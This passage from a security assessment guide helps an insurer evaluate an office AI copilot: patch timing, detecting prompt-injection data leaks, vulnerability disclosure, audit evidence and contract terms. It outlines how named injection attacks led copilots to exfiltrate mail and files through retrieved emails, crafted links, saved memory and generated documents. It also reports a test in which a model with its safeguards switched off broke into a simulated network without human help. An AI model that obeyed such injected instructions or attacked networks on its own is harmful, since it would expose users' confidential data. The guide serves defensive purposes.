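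AI is behind part of the growth. Epoch AI notes that reports jumped around the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners to find bugs. It is less clear whether this has helped attackers much. VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws found with AI and confirmed that 14 of them, or 1.3%, had been exploited. That is close to the rate for all flaws, and VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been overhyped.

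Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, adds that flaws found with AI are more likely to allow remote code execution. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and attributes the rise mainly to attackers turning published flaws into working attacks sooner. In one case, an AI agent run by a security company found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

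The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. VulnCheck's data stop in June, and November had more than twice as many CVEs as June. VulnCheck also asks whether attackers prefer flaws found by AI, while Google is concerned with how quickly attackers can use any published flaw. Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to compare a patched program with the old version and find what changed. Attackers' speed matters more to the insurer than their preference, because it determines how long an update can wait.

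In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published stronger evidence of what AI attackers could do. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 runs without human help. The network's design had passed a security review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

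The model had advantages that a criminal might not have. AISI had switched off its safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a customer of the public version could break into the insurer. Even so, at $50 an attempt, an attacker with an unrestricted model of this ability could afford to try thousands of firms, so being small and obscure offers little protection. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The most useful preparation for a small security team is being able to detect an intruder and disconnect a machine within an hour, at any time of day.

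### When to patch at once and when to wait

Some attackers exploit a disclosed flaw within hours, which is a reason to update immediately, but the compromised LiteLLM releases are a reason to wait three days before installing any new release. Often both rules can be followed, because the fix is already more than three days old when the flaw is publicized. The Transformers fix, for example, was available more than eleven weeks before the CVE.

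| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Routine release with no fix the insurer needs | Wait three days |
| Fix for a flaw that nobody can reach at the insurer | Wait three days and keep the port or feature closed |
| Fix for a reachable flaw, in a version more than three days old | Install it today |
| Fix for a reachable flaw, in a newer version, where staff can do without the feature | Switch the feature off, then wait three days |
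| Fix for a reachable flaw, in a newer version, where they can't | Install it within 24 hours, after the checks below |

The last rule accepts a small risk of installing a malicious release to avoid the much larger risk of leaving open a flaw that attackers are already using. Malicious versions of the LiteLLM package were available for a total of about four and a quarter hours between 1 January and 5 December 2026. A firm that installed the newest version once, at a random moment in that period, had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of getting one. The calculation doesn't apply to a machine that fetches every new release automatically, and an attacker could also disguise malware as an urgent fix.

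The engineer makes three checks before an urgent installation. First, the maintainers' own advisory must name the exact version being installed. Second, the project's source repository must contain a matching release, which neither malicious version had in March. Third, the new version must run for an hour on a test machine that holds no real keys and can't open outgoing connections, while the engineer watches for attempts to contact unfamiliar addresses. The live server should keep blocking outgoing connections even after these checks, because an attacker who controlled the whole project could pass the first two, and malware that waits more than an hour before acting could pass the third.

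Sometimes no patch exists, as when JFrog published the LMCache flaw before a fixed version was available. Sysdig set a good example for such cases when it advised LMDeploy users who couldn't upgrade to put a proxy in front of the server to remove image URLs from requests, or to switch off the image models. The assessor should record each temporary measure with an owner and an expiry date, because people forget about them once the news has passed.

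### Flaws in a hosted copilot

For the office copilot, the fourth and fifth questions are largely for the vendor to answer. In its record for SearchLeak, published on 4 June, Microsoft said that it had already fixed the flaw, that customers had nothing to do, and that the entry was there "to provide further transparency". It also marked the flaw as not exploited. A buyer can learn from a CVE of this kind what sort of flaw existed and how serious the vendor thinks it was. SearchLeak's record doesn't include the date the flaw first appeared or how Microsoft checked for exploitation. Customers learned how the attack worked when Varonis published its research, eleven days after the record came out.

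Even with nothing to install, the insurer has to find out whether anyone used the flaw against its staff, and for that it needs records of:

- each conversation, with the user, the time, and every email and file that the copilot retrieved
- each action, such as creating a file, calling a plug-in or saving something to memory
- each outside address that the copilot, its code sandbox or the vendor's other services contacted on the insurer's behalf

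The insurer can probably get the first two from the product's own audit log if the administrator has switched it on. Only the vendor has most of the third, and in several of the attacks described earlier the data left through the vendor's servers. The assessor should ask the vendor in writing for those records and how long it keeps them. CoSnitch took about eight months to fix, and an attacker could have found it before the researchers did, so a year is a sensible minimum for keeping records.

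| Route of the attack | What to search for |
|---|---|
| Link that contains a prompt | Links to the copilot with long phrases in the address, in mail and web logs |
| Email the victim never opened | An outside email that the copilot retrieved for many unrelated questions |
| Document that carries data out | Files created by the copilot that contain links to outside sites |
| Instruction saved in memory | Memory entries that the user doesn't recognise |

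The second search works because such an email has to match many possible questions, as the EchoLeak email did. The search will also find harmless newsletters, so someone has to read the results. If a search finds a real attack, the retrieval log shows which files were retrieved during the conversation, and the insurer should treat all of them as stolen. If the searches find nothing and the vendor can't supply its outgoing traffic records, the assessor should record the result as "unknown" instead of "no misuse".

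### Reporting a flaw

The insurer's own tests may uncover a flaw in the copilot or in vLLM. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and publishes afterwards. Many researchers set a 90-day deadline so that the vendor can't delay indefinitely. The assessor should use the project's private security contact, because a public bug report would inform attackers and maintainers at the same time.

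A report of an AI flaw should state how many attempts succeeded and how many failed, with the date and the product's settings, because a copilot may obey an injected instruction in one conversation and ignore it in the next. Otherwise, a vendor that tries the attack twice without success may close the report. Some vendors pay for such findings, as Microsoft did for ChatMate. Bounty programmes generally pay for a demonstrated effect, such as data leaving an account, and are much less likely to pay for odd model output alone.

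If the maintainers don't answer, the assessor can ask for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which stepped in over the SGLang flaws. VulnCheck also runs a free reporting service and can issue CVEs itself. Publishing without a fix gives attackers information, but it also lets users protect themselves, as SGLang users could by closing the affected port. Publishing seems right in such cases, but it is much harder to justify for a hosted product that only the vendor can change.

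Staying silent also puts users at risk, because they don't know that they need to protect the affected software. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings from its bug-hunting project but that only 126 had become published CVEs. More than 150 had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline without an update. Overloaded maintainers may be part of the reason.

Sysdig argues that a security advisory containing the flawed code is almost a set of instructions for an AI model to write the attack. Leaving out such details would slow some attackers down, but it would also make it harder for defenders to tell whether they are affected. Anyone who can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program can recover the details anyway. The reasonable compromise is to release the fix first, describe clearly which settings are vulnerable, and publish the technical account some days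 later.

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. They must also inform affected users. The timetable for severe security incidents that affect a product is similar, but manufacturers have a month to submit the final report.

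The Act covers hardware and software that companies sell or supply commercially in the EU. It does not cover a purely hosted service, but a remote service that a product needs to work counts as part of that product. An office copilot can be both a website and a feature of installed software, so the insurer should ask the vendor which parts it considers covered. Volunteer open-source projects have none of a manufacturer's duties, and organisations that support open-source software used commercially by others have lighter duties. A company that sells a product containing vLLM has the full duties of a manufacturer.

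The insurer only uses these products and built the claims tool for itself, so it has no duty to report under this Act. If it operates in the EU and medical details leak, it has separate duties under data protection and financial-sector rules. As a customer, it may get earlier warning of real attacks, but the manufacturer must report a vulnerability only once it learns that someone is exploiting it. On the published evidence, none of the copilot flaws described earlier would have met that condition, so the insurer will still hear about most such flaws from researchers.

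## Judging a vendor's security evidence and writing the contract

The insurer's contract for its office copilot is up for renewal. The assessor can test how the copilot responds to a hostile email, but can't see which of the vendor's engineers have access to customer data or how quickly the vendor fixes reported flaws. For those questions, the assessor depends on the many documents that vendors tend to send.

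### What each document covers

| Evidence | Who produces it | What they examine | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | An accounting firm the vendor hires | The design of the vendor's controls | One date | Whether the controls kept working |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Same | Design and operation of the controls | Often a year, already over | Services outside the scope |
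| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | How the company manages information security | Three years, with yearly audits | How well the product resists attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Same | How the company manages AI risks | Same | Same |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor | Its own AI controls | The day it answers | An outside audit |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Depends on the route | Depends on the route | Depends on the route | Depends on the route |
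| FedRAMP authorisation | An outside assessor and the US government | A cloud service's controls | Continuing | Sometimes the commercial version |
| Penetration test | Testers the vendor hires | The parts agreed in advance | Days or weeks | Other parts and later changes |
| Red-team report | The vendor's staff or hired testers | Ways to make the AI misbehave | Days or weeks | Attacks nobody tried |
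| System card | The model's developer | The model, mostly before release | Before release | The copilot built around the model |
| Bounty record | Outside researchers and the vendor | Whatever the researchers choose | Continuing | Flaws nobody found or reported |
| Questionnaire | The vendor | Whatever the buyer asks | The day it answers | Proof |

A SOC 2 report covers a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview* explains that the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company described its controls fairly, designed them suitably and operated them effectively throughout the audit period. The report is not a certification, as the Journal of Accountancy points out, though salespeople often call a vendor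 "SOC 2 certified".

The reports appear late. Microsoft's Office 365 audits run from 1 October to 30 September, and the auditor usually issues the report a few months later. A feature released in October 2025 would therefore first appear in a Type 2 report around the start of 2027. To fill the gap, Microsoft commissions a mid-year Type 1 audit of new services. It also issues quarterly bridge letters, in which it vouches for its own controls without an auditor.

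ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 are standards for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which a company handles information security (27001) or AI (42001). Auditors look at samples, as in the yearly audit of Microsoft 365 described in BSI's *Assessment Report*. A certificate may be a single page, so the buyer should also ask for the audit report and, for ISO 27001, the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it chose and explains why it left others out. The vendor's certificate doesn't cover its customers. A firm that needs certification for its own use of Copilot must hire an assessor to examine that use, according to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*.

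The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group, publishes a list of AI-specific controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 areas and a matching 320-question questionnaire. The controls address several of the problems that affected the products described earlier, including prompt injection, unsafe model formats and missing bills of materials.

STAR for AI, CSA's assurance programme for AI services, uses this list and publishes the results in the public STAR Registry. At Level 1, the vendor fills in the questionnaire itself. The vendor can also get a "Valid-AI-ted" badge, according to CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, but this still involves no outside audit. CSA describes the service behind the badge as AI-driven. Such software can check whether an answer is complete, but not whether it is true.

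The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has changed the requirements for STAR for AI Level 2. When it launched Level 2 in November 2025, a vendor needed an ISO 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score, according to CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. None of these required an auditor to test the AI controls one by one. Microsoft 365 obtained Level 2 that month, and *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) says that CSA had checked the questionnaires for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". CSA now offers routes through ISO 27001, ISO 42001 or SOC 2, and says that an assessor examines the extra controls. Two vendors with Level 2 may therefore have gone through quite different checks, so the insurer should ask each vendor for the date, the route and the name of whoever tested the controls.

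The newer AIUC-1 certificate includes an attack on the product. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers it, says an accredited auditor reviews the agent's live code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. That is much closer to what the insurer wants to know. But Sensiba earns money from these audits, and the number of prompts matters less than whether the testers adapt their attacks to the agent's replies. Bregkou also found that the second-quarter 2026 version had no separate control requiring a defence against prompt injection.

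SOC 2 may soon cover AI more directly. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new criteria and announced an AI assurance service with AIUC, the organisation behind AIUC-1, according to the AICPA's *Audit & Assurance* news. Comments on the criteria are due by mid-January, according to *Journal of Accountancy*, and KPMG expects the criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. For now, a buyer can't assume that a SOC 2 auditor looked at anything specific to language models.

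The US government uses FedRAMP to approve cloud services for federal agencies. Its assessors test a service against a long list of security controls, and the vendor has to keep reporting afterwards, which makes it one of the more demanding items in the table. But a vendor may run a separate version for government customers. Microsoft offers four Office 365 environments, three of them for US government use, with different services in each. The insurer could infer little about the version it buys from the approval of a government version.

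System cards are similarly limited because they describe a model, whereas the leaks in Copilot involved the web page, the code sandbox and other services around the model. The buyer also needs to know which model is answering. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reported in May 2026 that Copilot used GPT-5 by default and offered Anthropic's Claude models as an option, so one system card would not have covered all of Copilot's answers.

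### Reading one report

Suppose the copilot's vendor sends its newest SOC 2 Type 2 report. This extract is invented and doesn't describe Microsoft's report or any other real one:

| Part of the report | Text |
|---|---|
| Services covered | Mail, calendar, file storage and chat |
| Period | 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025 |
| Subcontractors | A cloud company hosts our language models. This report excludes its controls. |
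| Test of flaw repair | We inspected 25 repair tickets. No exceptions. |
| Test of access removal | 3 of 25 former employees kept access beyond the permitted 24 hours, one of them for 19 days. |
| Management response | We automated the removal of access in August 2025. |
| Customer's responsibilities | Review who can open shared files. Switch on audit logs. |

The auditor's report doesn't cover the copilot. It is still worth reading because it covers the mail and files the copilot draws on. But the auditor didn't examine how the copilot builds its prompts, runs code or displays answers, which is where researchers keep finding leaks.

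It is easy to overlook a product's absence from a scope list. Microsoft's public list of Office 365 services in scope names Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot. The separate Azure list includes "Copilot Studios", which a hurried reader might mistake for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it is a tool for building agents. According to *Staying Ahead of Compliance* (georgerozo, 2025), Microsoft had included Copilot in Type 1 audits by mid-2025 and planned Type 2 coverage for 2026. Public lists can lag behind the audits, so the assessor should check the scope statement in the report itself.

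As of December 2026, the period in the extract ended 14 months ago. The vendor could cover the time since then with bridge letters, but those contain only the vendor's own assurances. The assessor should ask when the next report is due and whether it will cover the copilot.

The auditor has also left out the company that hosts the models, a common practice called a carve-out. This is a large gap for a copilot, because every prompt goes to that company along with any mail and files the copilot has added. The assessor should ask for the host's own report and check that it covers the service the vendor uses.

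Microsoft says that exceptions are expected and that most examinations find some. A report without any isn't necessarily better, so the assessor should consider what each exception could have exposed. In this case, a former employee might have been able to read customers' mail for 19 days. Three cases out of 25 is 12%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 31%. The automated process was at most two months old when the audit period ended, so the assessor should ask for more recent figures.

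The clean result for flaw repair is weaker evidence than it looks. A sample of 25 tickets without an exception is compatible with about 11% of all tickets breaking the repair rule, by the same calculation used for the insurer's clean attack tests. The vendor also sets the rule, so if it allows 180 days to repair a serious flaw, a ticket closed after 150 days passes.

The auditor assumes that customers carry out the responsibilities listed at the end of the report, a section few people read. For the insurer, these are the access review and the copilot's audit log. If either is missing, the insurer can't rely on the vendor's controls to make up for it.

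### Certificates held while flaws were open

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced on 25 March 2025 that the certification body Mastermind had issued Copilot's first certificate under that standard. Researchers had told Microsoft in January about EchoLeak, a zero-click leak in Copilot (SiliconANGLE, *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025), and the leak was still open when Microsoft received the certificate.

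Much the same happened with the second audit a year later, which Neowin dates to March 2026. Help Net Security reports that the auditor recorded no failures to meet the standard and suggested no improvements. At the time, Microsoft was still fixing the flaw behind ChatMate, the attack through the code sandbox.

| Flaw | Microsoft received the report | Repair finished | ISO 42001 status |
|---|---|---|---|
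| EchoLeak | January 2025 | About five months later | First certificate announced in March 2025 |
| ChatMate | 10 February 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | Clean audit in March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Date not published | Early June 2026 | Certified |
| ReLeak | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | Certified |

CoSnitch isn't in the table because it affected the consumer version of Copilot, which the certificate doesn't cover.

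Microsoft and its auditor can reasonably answer that the certificate attests that Microsoft has a system for managing AI risks, and that no large product is free of flaws. When a company receives a report of a flaw, ranks it, fixes it and pays the researcher, the system is working as intended. By that standard, an auditor could see an unfixed flaw and correctly find nothing wrong with the system.

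An auditor with a few days and a sample of records was unlikely to discover that a Teams service would fetch any address it received. Researchers had to attack the product to find that flaw. A red-team exercise might have found it, and AIUC-1 at least includes an attempt at similar testing.

However, an audit could have caught some problems. ForcedLeak worked because a domain on Salesforce's list of permitted addresses had expired. An auditor who asked when the list was last reviewed and checked a few entries could have found the problem in an afternoon. ISO 42001 also requires continual improvement, so after EchoLeak an auditor could reasonably have asked whether Microsoft had checked every other permitted address for the same fault. Bing was one of those addresses, and attackers could still have used it in SearchLeak and ReLeak. Customers can look for that question in the audit report on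 Microsoft's Service Trust Portal and ask Microsoft about it if it isn't there.

The dates in these cases show that a buyer can't treat the certificate as evidence that strangers can't extract data through the product. The cases don't show whether certified vendors have fewer incidents than others. Microsoft's products attract far more researchers than a small vendor's, so more of its flaws become public. A fair comparison would need vendors with similar sizes, products and levels of outside attention.

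### When the auditor is the problem

LiteLLM shows another way for a certificate to mislead. On 25 March 2026, the day after attackers put malware into its package, the company's website still displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 badges, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM*. LiteLLM had obtained them through Delve, a compliance start-up.

Critics have accused Delve of generating fake compliance data and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* notes that Delve's founder denies this. Even a careful audit might not have prevented the attack. SOC 2 has a criterion for managing suppliers, which TechInformed identifies as CC 9.2. An auditor applying it could have asked why an outside scanner ran in the same environment as the token for publishing releases, but might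 not have thought to.

LiteLLM left Delve, and its chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify with Delve's competitor Vanta and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The October attack began with a key that LiteLLM's staff had exposed in May and never revoked, so someone reading the new report should check whether its period includes those months and how the auditor tested the revocation of leaked keys.

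Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that the push for cheap, high-volume SOC reports may reduce their quality. In separate ethics guidance, the journal says that an auditor's independence is at risk if a tool vendor can limit the audit's scope, timing or access to evidence. The journal also reports that AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work, starting on 1 June. Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) tells buyers not to treat a SOC 2 report as a formality.

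The insurer can quickly check the auditor's licence or accreditation, and ask who chose the auditor and who wrote the system description. A description that would fit any software company, with no mention of how this product works, is a bad sign. So is a Type 2 report that covers a longer period than the company has existed.

### The frameworks that assessors use

Vendors often say that they "align with" a framework, which may mean little more than having read it.

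| Framework | What it is | Binding? | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Requirements for management systems | No, unless a contract requires them | Yes |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | List of controls | No | Through STAR for AI |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Guidance on security priorities | No | No |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Selections from NIST's list of controls | No, for private firms | No |
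| OWASP lists for language models and agents | Lists of common risks | No | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attack techniques | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European baseline requirements for AI security | No, unless a law or contract requires it | An assessor can check conformity |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law on high-risk AI systems | Yes, once it applies | Conformity assessment before sale |

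*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The first part is the relevant one for judging a copilot. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026, so a vendor that claims to follow the profile should say which version it means. NIST is also developing control overlays, known as COSAiS, which are more specific than the profile because each one selects and adapts controls for a particular use of AI.

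The OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS are most useful for planning a test, because the assessor can check them for attacks the plan has missed. The OWASP list for language models begins with prompt injection, and the one for agents adds risks that come from letting a model act. ATLAS organises attacks by the attacker's aim, such as gaining access or moving data out, and includes real cases. EN 304 223 is a better basis for questions about how the vendor works, because its 13 principles follow a system from design to disposal.

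An assessor can save time with a published mapping between frameworks. Bregkou compared the 247 controls in CSA's list with several others:

| Compared with | Controls fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk guidance | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The table compares the subjects that the documents cover, so a vendor with an ISO 42001 certificate can't use the first row to show that it already meets nearly all of CSA's controls. ISO 42001 sets high-level requirements and lets the company decide how to meet them, whereas CSA's controls are more detailed. Of AIUC-1's 104 gaps in the table, 97 are there because it leaves general security, such as locks on buildings and checks on staff, to ISO 27001 and SOC 2.

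### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their use. Where relevant, providers must address poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to make a model fail, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so a provider has to justify what is appropriate for its system.

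These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

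The Annex III list includes software that ranks job applicants and software that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not an office copilot that summarises mail. If the insurer's developers extended the claims tool to help set health premiums, the tool would probably become a high-risk system. The insurer would then be its provider and would have to meet Article 15 itself. Using the office copilot to rank job applicants could have a similar effect, so the insurer's rules for staff should forbid both uses unless the legal team approves them.

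A vendor that advertises a copilot as "compliant with Article 15" today is claiming to comply with a rule that doesn't yet apply and may never apply to that product. The insurer can still use the article's list of attacks to ask how the vendor deals with each.

### Asking better questions

"Do you protect against prompt injection?" invites the answer "yes". Microsoft could truthfully have given that answer before EchoLeak, because it had a filter for injected instructions. A useful question asks for a number, a date or a document that the assessor can check:

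- Which of your own services will fetch an address that appears in the copilot's answer, and when did someone last review that list?
- How many reported flaws that could expose customer data are open today, and how old is the oldest?
- When you last said that a flaw had affected no customers, which logs had you searched and how far back did they go?
- How often did attacks succeed against the current product, how many attempts did each tester have, and could they adapt?
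- Which companies run the models, and can their staff read our prompts?

Given the experience with EchoLeak and ChatMate, the second question matters most. The vendor can answer with a number and an age, without describing the flaws, and these would give attackers almost nothing. If the vendor refuses to provide them, the assessor should record the refusal as a gap in the evidence.

The vendor has probably already answered CSA's 320 questions. The assessor should ask for those answers instead of sending an equally long new questionnaire, and use the time saved on the five questions above.

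### Contract terms

Documents describe the past. The contract has to deal with what the vendor changes or discovers later.

| Subject | What the insurer asks for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of learning that someone has accessed the insurer's data | The insurer has its own legal deadlines and can't see the vendor's servers |
| Repaired flaws | Notice within 7 days of the repair, with the dates of the exposure and what to search for | Customers learned how SearchLeak worked 11 days after Microsoft's notice |
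| Repair time | Repair within 90 days, or the vendor switches the feature off | EchoLeak stayed open for about five months |
| Logs | One year of prompts, retrieved files, actions and outgoing requests | Stolen data may leave through the vendor's servers |
| Testing | Permission to attack the insurer's own account, using invented data | The vendor may otherwise treat a test as a real attack |
| Model changes | 14 days' notice of a new model, tool or data source, which stays off until the insurer turns it on | A newer model can be easier to fool |
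| Subcontractors | A current list, 30 days' notice of additions and a right to leave | An excluded company may handle every prompt |
| Data use | No training on the insurer's data, and a limit on how long anyone keeps prompts | Prompts may contain medical details |
| Exit | Export of logs and settings, then deletion of all copies within 60 days | Search indexes and saved memories hold copies of the insurer's files |

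A vendor will resist some of these terms. Telling thousands of customers about a flaw before repairing it would help attackers, so the second row starts from the repair. The vendor could still warn customers earlier to keep a feature off for a while, without explaining why. The 90-day limit is also hard to meet, and Microsoft might have missed it with the Bing route in ReLeak. That is a reason to include the option of switching the feature off, as GitHub did with images in Copilot Chat.

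An insurer with 2,000 employees can't rewrite a large software company's standard contract, but the law may require some protections. If the insurer operates in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires its contracts with technology suppliers to cover matters such as incident support, the location of data and termination. For services that support critical or important functions, the Act also requires audit rights and an exit plan. Vendors with many financial customers have usually prepared terms to meet these requirements. Georgerozo, for example, mentions Microsoft guides that map the company's controls to the Act. The insurer should ask for the vendor's terms before drafting its own.

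If the insurer can negotiate only a few terms, logs and notice of model changes should come first. It needs logs to tell whether a flaw exposed its data, and notice to know when to repeat its tests. A promise of large damages is less useful than it appears, because the vendor will cap the sum and the insurer would have to prove a theft that left no record. A right to cancel and recover prepaid fees is easier to use.

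The insurer can set some conditions without the vendor's agreement. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft lets business customers disable models from outside suppliers. The insurer's administrator can also turn off web access today. To practise leaving the vendor, the insurer can switch the copilot off for a day and see which work stops.

The insurer has no contract to negotiate for vLLM, which it downloads free of charge. The same is true of LiteLLM unless the insurer buys a support agreement. Without a contract, it has to rely on the checks and updates described earlier.

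### The decision

The assessor should recommend accepting the copilot without conditions only if the evidence covers the product itself, the insurer's own tests found no way to extract data, and the firm could tolerate losing whatever the copilot can reach. Few office copilots would meet all three criteria today.

The insurer should refuse a copilot that shows users files they have no permission to open, or one that can't be kept away from data whose loss would be intolerable. It should normally also refuse a vendor that both forbids testing and withholds logs, because it couldn't check anything the vendor said. A missing certificate is a much weaker reason to refuse. A small vendor with no certificate but a recent penetration test, good logs and frank answers may be a better choice than a certified vendor that doesn't answer questions.

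The insurer's record might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Office copilot, hosted by the vendor, for 2,000 staff |
| Decision | **Accept with conditions**, for 12 months |
| Responsible | Head of IT |
| Evidence from the vendor | SOC 2 Type 2 report to September 2025, copilot not covered; ISO 42001 certificate, copilot covered |
| Fixed tests | 300 attempts with 60 texts; no marker data left the firm |
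| Adaptive tests | One success in two days, through a link in a document the copilot saved |
| Permissions | The marker in the forbidden file never appeared |
| Gaps | No audit report for the company that hosts the models; age of the oldest open flaw unknown |
| Before signing | Exclude medical files and personnel investigations; switch off web access, memory and file creation; disable the contract archive plug-in until it uses each employee's own login |
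| In the contract | One year of logs, including outgoing requests; 14 days' notice of model changes; permission to test |
| Within 90 days | Vendor supplies the model host's report and a date for adding the copilot to its SOC 2 audit |
| Switch off if | A test extracts data again, the vendor reports a theft, or a serious flaw stays open for more than 90 days |
| Next review | After any change of model, and in six months at the latest |

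The head of IT signs the record because the assessor can describe the risk but has no authority to accept it for the firm. If the vendor won't provide logs of outgoing requests, the insurer could still renew, but it should also exclude legal advice and unpublished financial results from the copilot's search, because without the logs it couldn't find out later whether someone had taken them.
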